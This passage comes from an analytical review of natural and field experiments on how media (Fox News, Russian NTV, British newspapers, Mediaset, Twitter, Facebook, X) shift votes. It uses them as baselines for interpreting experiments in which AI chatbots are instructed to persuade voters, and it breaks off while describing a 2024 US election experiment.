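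People also watch slightly less MSNBC when Fox has a lower channel number, so part of the effect could come from watching less MSNBC rather than more Fox. Martin and Yurukoglu test this by using both channels' positions to predict viewing of both. The within-state Fox estimate hardly changes, at 0.158 points per minute with an interval from 0.040 to 0.336. With controls for satellite viewing, it falls to 0.101 and the interval includes zero.

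The instrument also makes the estimated effect bigger, which is odd because Republicans tend to choose Fox, so one would expect a plain comparison to be too high. A plain comparison of zip codes in the same state, with the same kind of controls, gives 0.017 points for each extra minute of Fox, about a ninth of the instrument-based estimate. Martin and Yurukoglu offer two explanations. Nielsen's zip code figures come from small samples, and random errors in a measure of viewing pull its apparent effect toward zero. And people whose viewing depends on a channel number probably have weak political attachments, which would make them easier to persuade than the average viewer. Both are plausible, but the second means that the larger estimate shouldn't be applied to Fox's whole audience.

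### MSNBC and the meaning of an imprecise zero

The same method gives no clear answer for MSNBC. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that an extra minute of MSNBC a week lowers the Republican share by 0.099 points within states, with an interval from a fall of 0.259 to a rise of 0.039. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is about two thirds the size of the one for Fox, so this is not evidence that MSNBC had no effect. In one version, with controls for satellite viewing, the interval excludes zero.

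The result for MSNBC may be weaker partly because people watched less of it, about 10 minutes a week in the Nielsen data compared with 43 for Fox, and because it adopted a more liberal slant only from about 2006. Channel position is also a more doubtful instrument for MSNBC. The channel tended to have lower numbers in places whose demographics predicted a lower Republican vote, which is what we would see if cable companies had placed it to suit local tastes. Martin and Yurukoglu reply that Fox's position shows a relationship of similar size, so both news channels may have had lower numbers in less Republican areas.

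### From a few minutes to a whole channel

The regressions measure what happens when viewing changes by a few minutes. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated what would have happened without Fox by building a model of viewers who choose what to watch, are influenced by it, and then vote. They tuned the model until the same regressions, run on its simulated voters, gave results close to those from the real data.

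Each simulated voter has a position on a line from left to right, and so does each channel. If *r* is the voter's position, *c* the channel's, and *T* the hours watched per week, the voter's position a year later is

(*r* + ρ × *T* × *c*) ÷ (1 + ρ × *T*)

plus a random shock. The estimated value of ρ, which sets the strength of influence, is 0.052. An hour of Fox a week therefore moves a voter about 5 percent of the way toward Fox in a year. If the voter keeps watching and nothing else changes, the distance closed is about 18 percent after four years and 33 percent after eight.

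Taking Fox off every cable system, while leaving it on satellite, lowers the simulated Republican share of the presidential vote as follows:

| Election | Simulated loss without Fox on cable, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 |
| 2004 | 3.59 |
| 2008 | 6.34 |

The growth has several causes. Fox's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008. The channel's language also moved to the right, according to a measure that compares phrases in its transcripts with those that members of Congress use. The third cause is an assumption in the formula that influence accumulates from year to year.

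These predictions describe conditions that nobody observed, so they need much stronger assumptions than the 0.3-point estimate. The model assumes that no viewer reacts against a channel's slant, and it leaves out the decision whether to vote. It also assumes that an hour of viewing moves a viewer toward a channel's position by the same fraction of the distance between them, whichever channel it is. The channels' positions are fairly close together when measured from transcripts alone, so the model also estimates how far apart viewers perceive them to be, which multiplies the differences by about 17.

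The largest extrapolation is in the amount of viewing. Average viewing in the 2008 zip code data was 49 minutes a week, about 20 times the change that the instrument produces. Multiplying 49 minutes by 0.12 points per minute gives 5.9 points, close to the model's 6.34. So the 2008 figure is roughly what one gets by assuming that every minute of Fox viewing matters as much as the few that depend on its channel number. The model does allow the effect to differ between voters, with three more minutes a week in 2008 raising the chance of voting Republican by 1.0 points for a centrist and 0.4 for the median Republican. But the evidence for these differences comes largely from the model's structure.

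The 2008 regressions also allow a cruder check, because about 6 percent of zip codes still had no Fox on their main cable system. Combining the coefficients for access and position suggests that a zip code with Fox at an average position voted 0.3 to 1.1 points more Republican than one with neither Fox nor MSNBC. This is far below 6.34, but the figures behind it are imprecise, and the places without Fox may have been unusual in other ways.

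The model's estimates become even larger as the scenarios get further from the data. In the model, a single owner of CNN, Fox and MSNBC who was free to choose their slant could have swung the 2008 vote by 29 points. Simulated voters also prefer news that agrees with them and then move toward its views, which makes them like it more, but over ten years this raises a standard index of polarization by only about 2.5 percent.

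### A persuasion rate of 58 percent

Martin and Yurukoglu also use the simulated voters to calculate persuasion rates for Fox of 58 percent in 2000, 27 percent in 2004 and 28 percent in 2008. DellaVigna and Kaplan had estimated the rate for 2000 at 3 to 28 percent.

The two sets of numbers measure different things. The model's rate is the share of Fox viewers who start an election cycle as Democrats and finish it supporting the Republican. It excludes nonvoters, whom the entry study counts as persuadable. It also covers a whole cycle of repeated influence and uses a continuous measure of viewing, whereas the entry study counts people who pass a viewing threshold.

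A more serious difference is that the definition, read literally, counts every Democrat who switched, not only those who switched because of Fox. Simulated voters also switch because of random shocks and national swings. The size of the 2000 figure, 58 percent, suggests that this matters. About 17 percent of households watched Fox that year. If a third of those viewers started as Democrats and Fox alone converted 58 percent of them, the Republican share would have risen by more than 3 points, but the same model estimates that Fox raised it by only 0.46 points.

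The model's rates are therefore a poor baseline for anything else. The estimate of 0.12 to 0.15 points per weekly minute is more useful, as long as readers remember that it reflects years of viewing.

### Two decades of elections

A channel number can serve as an instrument in any year with election results, so researchers can check whether the effect lasted. In *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021) compared counties within the same state separately for each office and election period between 1998 and 2020, making 36 comparisons in all. They had viewing data for only four of those years, so they mostly skipped the first stage and related the vote directly to Fox's channel position.

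The units differ from those in the earlier study. The table shows how much a channel position one standard deviation lower raised the Republican share. One standard deviation is about 29 places, and a position that much lower adds about 7 minutes of viewing a week.

| Office | Effect in percentage points | When the effect becomes statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.1 in 2004, 0.4 in 2008, 0.5 in 2012, 0.6 in 2016 and 2020 | From 2012 |
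| Senate | About 0.5 to 0.75 since 2014 | Weakly in 2014, clearly from 2016 |
| House | About 0.6 to 1.6 since 2012 | From 2018 |
| Governor | About 0.6 in recent elections | In the second half of the 2010s |

In presidential races, 0.6 points for 7 minutes of viewing is about 0.09 points per minute, a little below the earlier study's estimate. The evidence for 2008 is weaker than in that study, with an effect of 0.37 points and a standard error of 0.25. Ash and colleagues attribute this imprecision to using counties instead of zip codes.

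Converting these results into an effect of viewing gives imprecise estimates. For a one-standard-deviation increase in viewing, which is far more than 7 minutes, the two-stage estimate is 18.5 points in 2020 (standard error 8.6) and 45.5 points in 2012 (standard error 45.1). The 2012 estimate also relies on viewing numbers that Ash and colleagues filled in from 2008 and 2020.

They conclude that Fox's effect grew steadily from 2004 to 2016 and then leveled off. This growth could depend on the unit of measurement, because Fox's channel position varied much more between counties in later years, with a standard deviation of 12 places in 2008 and 38 in 2016. If each year's result uses that year's own standard deviation, the effect per place fell by about half, from 0.03 to 0.016 points, while the effect per standard deviation rose. If every year's result uses the same unit of 29 places, the effect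 per place grew as well.

The similar results across offices suggest, as the Senate results from 2000 did, that Fox changes how people feel about the parties and not just about particular candidates. Surveys of about 661,000 Americans support this. In recent years, a channel position one standard deviation lower raised the share who call themselves Republicans by about 0.75 percentage points, though the result is only weakly significant for some periods. Their policy views shifted by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The published version, *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024), also concludes that Fox moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right, and that this helped Republicans at several levels of government over the past decade. *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government* (Ash and Galletta, 2023) uses the same instrument and finds that Fox reduced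 local revenue and spending and improved local Republicans' chances of election.

### When party labels don't help

These studies don't establish which voters Fox influences. PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* quotes the researchers asking whether it mainly influences people who already lean Republican. Fox has little room to change how such people vote in a general election, but a great deal in a primary, where every candidate is a Republican.

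*Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) studies the Tea Party, a right-wing movement that rose within the Republican Party in 2009. Fox gave Tea Party candidates more airtime than CNN or MSNBC did, especially before the 2010 primaries. Li and Martin collected votes for 74 Tea Party candidates for the House in 16 states and compared zip codes in the same district, where voters had the same choice of candidates. Lowering Fox's channel position by one standard deviation raised the Tea Party candidate's vote share by 2.03 points.

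They describe this as at least as large as Fox's effect in general elections for Congress. Within a district, one standard deviation is only about 10 channel positions, so the effect is about 0.2 points per position, compared with 0.027 in the 2008 presidential election. The effect is probably larger in primaries because voters know little about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. They found no effect on turnout, which would fit with Fox changing the minds of regular primary voters, although their measure of turnout is rough.

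A channel position one standard deviation lower also raised contributions to Tea Party candidates by $404 per zip code, or 11 percent of the average. It had no detectable effect on contributions to other Republicans, though the difference between these two effects is uncertain. Fox's position had no detectable effect on attendance at the Tea Party's first big rallies, in April 2009. Li and Martin suggest that attending a rally takes more time and effort than voting, so persuasion alone may not be enough to get people to attend.

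The rally result may also reflect who the compliers are. Channel position changes viewing by similar amounts in most groups, but by less among the oldest and the most conservative viewers, and many of the people at Tea Party rallies were retired. Li and Martin add that people who never watch Fox may hear its arguments from neighbors who do. If so, the effect on a zip code's vote is real, but dividing it by minutes watched wrongly attributes to viewing some votes that changed through conversation.

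## Choosing a baseline among other media studies

The Fox News effect is one estimate in a wide range. In 1999 an independent television channel in Russia reduced the vote for the government's party by almost nine percentage points. In American general elections, the average effect across dozens of experiments with canvassing, phone calls and mail is about zero. AI assistants can look dangerous or harmless depending on which respectable study they are compared with, so it helps to know what makes the measured effect larger or smaller before choosing one.

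The estimates vary partly because they use different units. The Russian figure compares places that could and could not receive a channel, a well-known British figure describes people who read a newspaper regularly, and a Twitter figure describes counties with 10 percent more users. Converted to persuasion rates, these three fall between about 8 and 17 percent. The near-zero results remain near zero under any conversion, so they need a different explanation.

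### One voice or many

When Russia elected a parliament in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel that the government did not control. About three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places that could receive NTV with places that could not. Access to NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The main doubt is that places with a good signal differed from the rest in size and wealth, so the estimates depend on the controls, as the Fox estimates do.

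These are availability effects, and they are more than ten times the size of Fox's. The persuasion rate is much less dramatic. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put it at about 8 percent for the opposition's gain, because so many Russians watched NTV where they could. (The rate for the government's loss is far higher, since its denominator includes only people who would otherwise have supported the government.)

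Two features of the election probably made NTV more persuasive. Viewers without the channel heard little on television that contradicted the government. The government's party was also only about three months old, so voters had little loyalty to it.

German radio shows the effect of content even more clearly, because the message reversed while the transmitters stayed in place. Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in signal strength to compare areas with better and worse reception. While the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and switched the broadcasts to pro-Nazi content, and by the March election, about five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis. It is unclear how far the second result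 applies elsewhere, because arrests and newspaper closures during that campaign left radio with few competitors.

Adena and colleagues also found that later antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history and backfired where it did not. An average over the whole country would have hidden both effects.

Voters in an American general election are in nearly the opposite position. They hear from both sides for months, and the ballot lists each candidate's party. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, campaigns or researchers randomly chose who would get a visit, a call or a leaflet. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate is zero.

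They found exceptions. Contact early in a campaign could change people's stated preferences if a survey followed soon afterward, but the effect disappeared by election day. Campaigns could also move votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who cared about it. Persuasion also worked more often in primaries and ballot measures. The main limitation is that the average measures the effect of one more contact on people who have already had plenty, not what would happen if one side stopped campaigning.

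Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) come closer to that question in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, which compares neighboring counties that see different numbers of advertisements because they lie on opposite sides of a television market boundary. The total volume of advertising had no detectable effect on turnout. But when one party's advantage in advertising grew by one standard deviation, the gap between the parties' vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point. Campaigns buy more advertising where they expect it to help, but they buy it for a whole market, so the counties at its edges make a fairly good comparison.

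### A familiar paper changes sides

An assistant that millions of people already use might acquire a slant after an update or on its owner's instructions. British newspapers provide a close parallel. The *Sun*, the country's best-selling paper, had stridently backed the Conservatives for years. On the second day of the 1997 election campaign, it endorsed the Labour leader, Tony Blair, on its front page. Three smaller papers that had made no endorsement in 1992 also endorsed Labour.

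According to published accounts, Rupert Murdoch, who owned both the *Sun* and Fox News, ordered the change himself, partly because Blair had offered him policy concessions. The paper was therefore probably not just following its readers, which helps the research design.

Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, used a survey that interviewed the same people four times before four newspapers switched their support to Labour, and once after the 1997 election. They identified the papers' readers from the 1996 interviews, before anyone could have chosen one of these papers for its support of Labour. Among people who did not read the four papers, Labour's share of the vote rose from 32.2 percent in 1992 to 43.0 percent in 1997. Among readers it rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent, an increase 8.6 percentage points larger than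 among non-readers.

Starting from the 49.7 percent of readers who would presumably have voted Labour without the switch, 8.6 points is a persuasion rate of about 17 percent. (This leaves out nonvoters, as the survey analysis does.)

Ladd and Lenz then adjusted for differences between readers and non-readers, sometimes by matching each reader with a similar non-reader. The table gives the extra shift to Labour in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

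| Readers | Number of people | Simple comparison | Range with controls or matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four papers | 211 | 8.6 (3.0) | 9.6 to 14.0 |
| Habitual readers of the four | 102 | 12.7 (4.1) | 13.4 to 25.7 |
| The *Sun* only | 159 | 6.2 (3.4) | 8.2 to 12.6 |
| The other three papers | 52 | 16.1 (5.7) | 16.0 to 23.6 |

The simple comparison is a better baseline than the figure people tend to remember from this study, that newspapers moved a quarter of their readers. That figure comes from the 25.7 in the second row, which has a standard error of 9.0, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 43 points. Like several of the adjusted estimates, it is also the effect on someone who voted Conservative in 1992 and was average in most other characteristics. Such a person had more room to move than the average reader.

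The checks for bias are fairly strong. In 1996 readers were 6.6 points more likely than others to favor Labour, the same gap as in 1992, so their extra shift toward Labour came after the last interview before the papers switched. Another 120 people had read one of the four papers earlier but given it up by 1996, and they moved toward Labour 3.6 points less than other nonreaders did, with a standard error of 3.8. The main weakness is that the estimate depends on the self-reported votes of 211 people, only eight of whom read the *Financial Times*. Ladd and Lenz also can't separate the effect of the endorsements from that of the change in news coverage that came with them.

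A later analysis, *'It's The Sun wot won it'* (2016), associates the *Sun*'s 1997 endorsement of Labour with about 525,000 extra Labour votes. This is 13 percent of Labour's lead of 3.9 million, near the middle of the 8 to 20 percent that Ladd and Lenz suggest. The paper also associates the *Sun*'s return to the Conservatives in 2010 with about 550,000 extra Conservative votes. Both times, readers changed their party preference but not their underlying political views, which suggests that they took the endorsement as advice about whom to vote for.

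An earlier study of the same election had found no relationship between reading the *Sun* and changing one's vote. It held its first interviews two to four weeks into the official campaign, after the endorsement, so it counted anyone the newspaper had persuaded at once as already a Labour supporter. A study of an AI model's update could repeat this mistake by interviewing people only after the new version was in use.

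The effect may have been partly due to surprise. Studies of newspaper endorsements usually find that they persuade 1 to 5 percent of readers, and most endorsements are predictable. Readers learn more when a paper that has always attacked Labour endorses it than when the *Daily Mirror*, which always supports Labour, does so. If so, the British figures would overstate the influence of an assistant whose political lean users already know.

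### Weeks, years and childhoods

Endorsements and campaign leaflets affect votes over days or weeks, if at all. Evidence from Italian television shows that a source can affect votes over decades, even if its content isn't political.

Silvio Berlusconi built his Mediaset network in the early 1980s by buying up local stations. In 1985 about half of Italians could receive a high-quality signal, and by the end of 1990 almost everyone could. The channels carried no news programs until 1991. Entertainment took up 63 percent of their airtime and movies 27 percent, while the state broadcaster gave 34 percent of its airtime to news and 22 percent to educational programs. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993, three months before an election.

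Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared municipalities that had Mediaset before 1985 with similar ones that got it later. To isolate differences in reception caused by terrain, they controlled for how strong the signal would have been without hills in the way, and compared places within the same electoral district and local labor market. Early access raised Forza Italia's vote in 1994 by about 1 percentage point, and the effect lasted through five elections, until 2008.

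The one-point effect came from only a few extra years of access, because everyone had the channels by 1990.

The estimate hardly changes when the sample is limited to towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. No one would have built a transmitter to win over towns that small, so they probably received Mediaset by chance.

Survey data on individuals show a much larger effect, close to 10 points, among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when they first had access. These groups watched the most television, but Durante and colleagues think it affected them differently. The children grew up to score lower on literacy and numeracy tests and to be less interested in politics, and Forza Italia did well among such voters. The older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its news, which favored Berlusconi. Hardly any of the children were old enough to vote in 1994, so the effect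 in that first election must have come from older viewers. That effect could therefore be due more to three years of slanted news than to a decade of game shows.

That is the main doubt about attributing this effect to entertainment. The evidence for entertainment is stronger in 2013. Forza Italia's advantage had disappeared by then, but places with early access gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology. Pro-Berlusconi news would not obviously have had that result.

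Short exposure tends to have weaker lasting effects. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, changed some of their views, and became less confident that Fox would report wrongdoing by Donald Trump. When the payments stopped, they mostly went back to Fox, and most of the changes had faded about two months later. The study measures beliefs and attitudes more convincingly than votes, and it covers only people willing to watch CNN for money.

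The effects of campaign advertising can fade even faster. In 2006, the Texas governor's reelection campaign let researchers randomize where and when its first television advertisements ran. *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) reports that the advertisements had a strong effect on voting preferences in daily polls, but that it was gone within about a week. Because the polls measured stated preferences months before the election, the experiment is better evidence of how quickly effects fade than of how advertising changes votes.

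These results are compatible because watching Fox every evening for four years keeps renewing an effect that would otherwise decay, while the effect of a single advertisement has to last until election day without being renewed. One conversation with an assistant therefore needs a different baseline from daily use.

### When more news matters more than slant

The Washington, DC area is covered by the left-leaning *Washington Post* and the right-leaning *Washington Times*. When a Supreme Court nominee withdrew in late October 2005, for example, the *Times* ran the headline "Miers Rules Herself Out", while the *Post* wrote that missteps had plagued the nomination from the start.

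Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, studied 3,347 households in a Virginia county that said they received neither the *Washington Post* nor the *Washington Times*. About a month before the state's election for governor, the researchers randomly assigned each household to receive a free ten-week subscription to the *Post*, a free ten-week subscription to the *Times*, or no subscription. A week after the election, 1,081 people answered questions about how they had voted.

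The *Post* and the *Times* both helped the Democrat, by similar amounts, although the obvious prediction is that the *Times* would help the Republican. A summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, gives the combined effect as 7.2 percentage points. For the *Post* alone, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate of 10.9 percent using an earlier version of the data. Their rate is far below Jun and Lee's figures because it treats every household that accepted the paper as having read it.

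The likely reason is that the news was bad for Republicans that autumn. President Bush's approval was falling and scandals were in the headlines, so even a friendly newspaper published stories that hurt the party. J-PAL also suggests that the Democratic candidate may have been conservative enough to appeal to *Times* readers.

The conclusion that slant mattered less than exposure is less certain than it sounds. The experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than 8.6 points between the two newspapers, so the *Post* might have helped the Democrat considerably more than the *Times* did. It also could not reliably detect an overall effect on the vote below about 7 points, so the measured effect of 7.2 points was barely large enough to detect. The newspapers had no detectable effect on turnout that year. They also had no detectable effect on political knowledge or stated opinions,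 which makes an effect on votes a little odd.

Still, the direction of the result suggests that even an assistant with no political lean could shift votes by telling people about events they would otherwise have missed, if those events happened to favor one party.

### Joining a platform and leaving it

Social media is more like an AI assistant than television is, because people use it for their own purposes and what they see depends on them. It also has no single editor, so researchers have to find out which way its content leans as well as whether it has an effect.

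Twitter owed much of its early growth to an advertising campaign at the March 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) identified people who followed the festival's account and had joined Twitter that month. Counties with more of these people gained users faster than counties whose festival followers had joined earlier, and the difference lasted for years. This difference has almost no relationship with election results from before Twitter existed, as far back as 1924.

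A county with 10 percent more Twitter users gave Trump a vote share about 0.2 percentage points lower in both 2016 and 2020. Around 22 percent of American adults used Twitter, so 10 percent more users means about two more people in every hundred. The resulting persuasion rates are 8.6 percent in 2016 and 9.4 percent in 2020. Fujiwara and colleagues rank Twitter's effect below those of Fox News and the *Washington Post*, and above NTV's. The comparison with Fox depends on the estimate used, because the corrected Fox rates run from about 3 to 10 percent, which would put Twitter within Fox's range.

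Fujiwara and colleagues argue that Twitter mostly swayed moderates and independents. They analyzed more than 460 million tweets about presidential candidates, and those about Trump were 70 percent more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. However, Trump was Twitter's most conspicuous user, and his own posts may have put moderates off. Twitter had no clear effect on House or Senate races, even in the same years. Fujiwara and colleagues find this reassuring, because Twitter contained much less about those candidates. But their figure might then reflect Twitter's effect on one unusual politician, whereas Fox helped Republicans running for many offices.

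Removing people's access to social media platforms has had less effect than the spread of those platforms. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) paid a random group of users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online, but had effects close to zero on turnout, polarization and opinions of the candidates. Leaving Facebook may have reduced self-reported votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the preregistered significance threshold.

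Many of the same researchers also ran an experiment that removed only political advertisements. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge, polarization or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential campaign advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, and many asked for money, so removing them took away little persuasion.

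Twitter's spread changes votes, while quitting Facebook hardly does. This may be partly because the platforms differ and candidates use them differently, but the studies also measure different effects. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks keeps the opinions they formed over the previous ten years, and their friends are still on it. The Twitter estimate covers years of use and includes effects on people who never opened the app but talked to someone who did.

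An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) supports the first of these explanations. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to either a chronological feed or one selected by X's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted toward conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

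The asymmetry arose because the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) had earlier switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no significant effect on their political attitudes. The X results suggest that this experiment may have come too late, after the algorithm had already influenced users, though many readers took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't influence politics.

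Gauthier and colleagues measured stated opinions, not votes, and neither feed changed which party people identified with. Their result also points the opposite way from the Twitter study's, as it covers the period after Elon Musk bought the company and changed what users see. An estimate of a platform's effect can go out of date when the platform's owner or algorithm changes, and so can an estimate of an assistant's effect when its developer replaces the model.

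### Stated votes, counted votes and published results

Researchers used actual vote counts for Fox, NTV and Mediaset, and for the main Twitter results. For the British newspapers, the free subscriptions and most of the randomized experiments, they relied on people's own reports of how they voted. People sometimes say they voted when they did not, and they may falsely say they supported the winner.

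DellaVigna and Kaplan summarize experiments in California in which a 30-second advertisement, hidden in a longer news clip, raised the sponsoring party's share of stated votes from 53.0 to 56.8 percent. That is a persuasion rate of 8 percent, about the same as NTV's. But the experiments measured the effect at its peak, while the Russian study measured what remained of it when people voted, so the similar rates don't mean that one advertisement is as persuasive as months of independent television.

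Effects on stated preferences aren't always large. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments during and after the 2016 primaries. They found that an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points and not reliably different from zero. Their sample was far larger than those in the California experiments, and most of their advertisements concerned presidential candidates, whom people already knew well.

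The difference in sample size matters because of selective publication. Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result, and journals are more likely to accept it. The bias is worst for small studies, which reach statistical significance only when the estimate is large.

The free newspaper experiment shows how much this could matter. Its detection limit of 7 points implies a standard error of about 3.6. Suppose a free newspaper raises the Democratic vote by 2 points, and many teams run an experiment of this size. About one team in 12 would find a significant gain for the Democrat, and those teams' estimates would average nearly 9 points. If only those teams published, readers would overestimate the effect more than fourfold. This is a reason to expect a larger repeat of the experiment to find an effect smaller than 7.2 points. It doesn't show that 7.2 is wrong, and Gerber and colleagues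 were open about their null results and small sample.

The best direct evidence of selective publication comes from a neighboring field, research on "nudges" such as reminder letters. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published nudge trials with all the trials that two large nudge units had run for American government agencies. Published nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the complete set. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for much of the difference.

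No one has a complete set like this for natural experiments on the media. A researcher who finds that a channel's arrival made no difference may never write a paper about it, and the Fox News study began as a draft that found no effect. The Facebook and Instagram studies are less exposed to this publication bias because the teams committed in advance to their main outcomes and to publishing the results. Kalla and Broockman's average is also less exposed because it includes nine experiments they ran themselves. The near-zero end of the range is therefore somewhat better protected from this bias than the high end, and a cautious reader would discount large estimates from small samples before using them.

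### Matching the baseline to the question

Campaign contact and advertising are the natural starting point for an AI whose operator has told it to persuade. Both deliver a deliberate message that the voter didn't ask for, and both have been tested in large randomized studies. Fox News is a poor match for a single conversation because its viewers chose to keep watching for years.

Ordinary use needs at least two baselines. The deactivation experiments indicate what might happen if people stopped using an assistant shortly before an election. They provide little evidence about the effects of years of use, and the studies of Twitter's spread and Mediaset are better guides to those. For a change in the assistant's behavior, the studies of the *Sun* and X's algorithm are closer comparisons than any study of a source that stayed the same.

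| Baseline | Estimate | AI question it suits | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact in general elections (Kalla and Broockman) | About zero on candidate choice | Can an AI told to persuade win votes in a well-publicized race? | Leaflets and short calls can't answer a voter's objections at length |
| Single advertisements (Coppock and colleagues) | 0.7 points on stated vote, not reliably different from zero | What does one short persuasive conversation do? | An advertisement lasts seconds and nobody replies to it |
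| Fox News on cable (DellaVigna and Kaplan, corrected by Martin and Yurukoglu) | About 0.3 points from availability | What if a new assistant with a steady lean reaches some places first? | Viewers chose a channel for its politics |
| British papers changing sides (Ladd and Lenz) | 8.6 points among readers | What if a familiar assistant suddenly acquires a lean? | The papers announced their endorsement, and an assistant's lean may be hidden |
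| X's feed algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | More conservative views on some issues, no change in party identification | What if a developer quietly changes what users see? | No data on votes |
| NTV in Russia (Enikolopov and colleagues) | 6.3 points for the opposition from availability | What if an assistant is the only independent source people have? | Most democracies have many sources |
| Free newspapers (Gerber and colleagues) | 7.2 points toward the Democrat from either paper | What if an assistant brings news to people who follow little of it? | Small sample, and the newspaper arrived whether or not people had a question |
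| Payments to watch CNN (Broockman and Kalla) | Changed beliefs and attitudes, mostly faded in about two months | What if partisans replace some of their usual news with an assistant? | CNN has its own slant, and viewers were paid |
| Facebook and Instagram deactivation (Allcott and colleagues) | Close to zero on turnout and opinions of candidates | What happens if users give up an assistant for a few weeks? | Earlier effects remain, and friends stay connected |
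| Spread of Twitter (Fujiwara and colleagues) | 0.2 points less for Trump with 10 percent more users | What does wide adoption do over several years? | Users see other people's posts, and the effect may be specific to Trump |
| Early access to Mediaset (Durante and colleagues) | About 1 point, lasting five elections | Can years of nonpolitical use affect votes? | Passive viewing, and the owner later ran for office |

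## Reading experiments in which AI is told to persuade voters

Researchers who study AI told to persuade voters can create their own comparisons, while those who study media effects have to wait for a cable company or newspaper owner to create one. But the AI results are still easy to misquote, because one experiment can yield figures of 1.4, 2.9 and 3.9 points that all seem to measure the same effect.

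### From recruitment to follow-up

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Participants come from online panels such as Prolific, where people take surveys for pay. They rate a candidate or a policy, usually from 0 to 100, and often write a few sentences about their reasons. The computer then assigns each person to a chatbot with particular instructions or to a control condition. After several exchanges, they answer the same questions again. Some studies invite them back weeks later.

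Asking the question before the conversation as well as after it makes the experiment much more precise. In an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, people's first answers and the version of the chatbot they talked to accounted for 94 percent of the variation in their second answers, so about 2,300 people were enough to detect a shift of three points. But people may stick to an answer they gave ten minutes earlier, or guess what the researchers hope to see.

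*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment and three others, carried out in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the three election experiments, everyone talked to a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates, so there was no neutral conversation for comparison. The main result is therefore the gap between people whose chatbots promoted opposing candidates. If each chatbot moves people 2 points toward its candidate, the gap is 4 points. Half the gap is the chatbots' average effect, but the data can't show whether the two were equally persuasive.

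In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the other common design, comparing people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Their figures therefore measure the effect of persuasion in one direction. Comparing them with Lin's figures without adjusting for this makes Lin's chatbots look twice as persuasive as they were.

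Participants' beliefs about the experiment also matter. Lin and colleagues told them that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and revealed the chatbot's instructions only in a debriefing. (According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), however, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.) People who believe an AI is neutral have less reason to argue back. The results may therefore apply better to an assistant with a hidden slant than to a chatbot that a campaign runs under its own name.

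### Harris, Trump and the 3.9 points

The US experiment took place in late August and early September 2024, with 2,306 participants. Half chose the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the other half chose a personal trait, such as integrity or competence. They explained their choice in writing. The chatbot received this explanation and their voting intentions, and it could search the web. Its instructions were to win support for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and to make the person more likely to vote if they already favored its candidate and less likely if they did not. The conversation lasted three rounds, which took roughly six minutes according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, or about eight according to the study's supplement.

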